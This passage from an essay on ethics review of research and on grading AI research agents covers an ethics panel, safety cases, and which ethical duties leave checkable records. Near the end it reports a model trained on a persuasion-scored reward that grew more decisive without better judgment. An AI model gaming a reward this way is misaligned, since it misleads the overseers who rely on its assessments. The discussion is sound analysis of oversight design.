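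Words alone could still satisfy the panel. One team was developing models to interpret satellite and similar images, and authoritarian states might use such models for surveillance. The team argued that these states already had better data, and it promised to work only on sustainability. Panellists replied that naming the possibility of malicious use "does not carry teeth" and suggested further steps, but they let the project through without requiring an answer.

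The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, and the funding programme kept the right to overrule it, so the threat of losing money was never carried out. The threat may still have influenced researchers. Among surveyed researchers whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67% said that the process influenced their design, compared with 58% of all those surveyed. This implies that roughly half or more of the researchers whose proposals passed at once said the same. They too had written a statement and received comments, so the writing or the advice may have mattered as much as the threat of losing money. However, these figures are self-reported.

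OpenAI now applies a similar order to its own work. Its September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. A safety case is also a text that has to satisfy a reader before work can continue, so it will be worth more than an impact statement only if the reader can examine the evidence behind it and is willing to stop the run.

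### Duties that leave no record

Some duties leave a record that settles most of the question. For others, a grader has only the text.

| Duty | Record that could be checked | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain consent | Consent register and list of data used | Whether people understood and felt free to refuse |
| Pay crowdworkers fairly | Payments and hours worked | Whether the work was harder than advertised |
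| Obtain ethics approval | The approval document and the study plan | Whether the committee judged well |
| Add safeguards before release | The released files | Whether the safeguards will hold |
| Foresee misuse | None at the time of writing | Nearly everything |
| Weigh benefits against harms | None | Whether the balance is right |

Checking the document itself matters even in the rows with good records, as the reused approval number in Marseille showed. Where no records exist, a developer can arrange for them to be kept. For example, the agent could ask participants a few questions about a consent form, and a separate program could store their answers. Those answers would be much better evidence that participants understood the form than a sentence in the report, although they can't show whether a student felt able to refuse a professor.

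Foreseeing misuse is harder, because it may happen years later and somewhere else. A grader can exclude boilerplate by asking for a forecast that names who might be harmed and how, but a specific forecast can still be wrong. A developer could give an agent old papers whose consequences are now known and score its forecasts against what happened. However, the agent may already have read about the outcomes, and correct forecasts of harms that nobody noticed or recorded would be scored as errors.

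There is no reference answer for whether a study's benefits outweigh its harms. Two careful people can agree on every fact about a study of 80 patients and still disagree about whether anyone should run it. A grader that scores the agent's argument is to some extent scoring persuasion. Under that kind of reward, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model became more decisive, but its judgments did not improve. A developer could reasonably ask the agent for the argument, give it to someone with the authority to stop the study, and leave it out of the reward.
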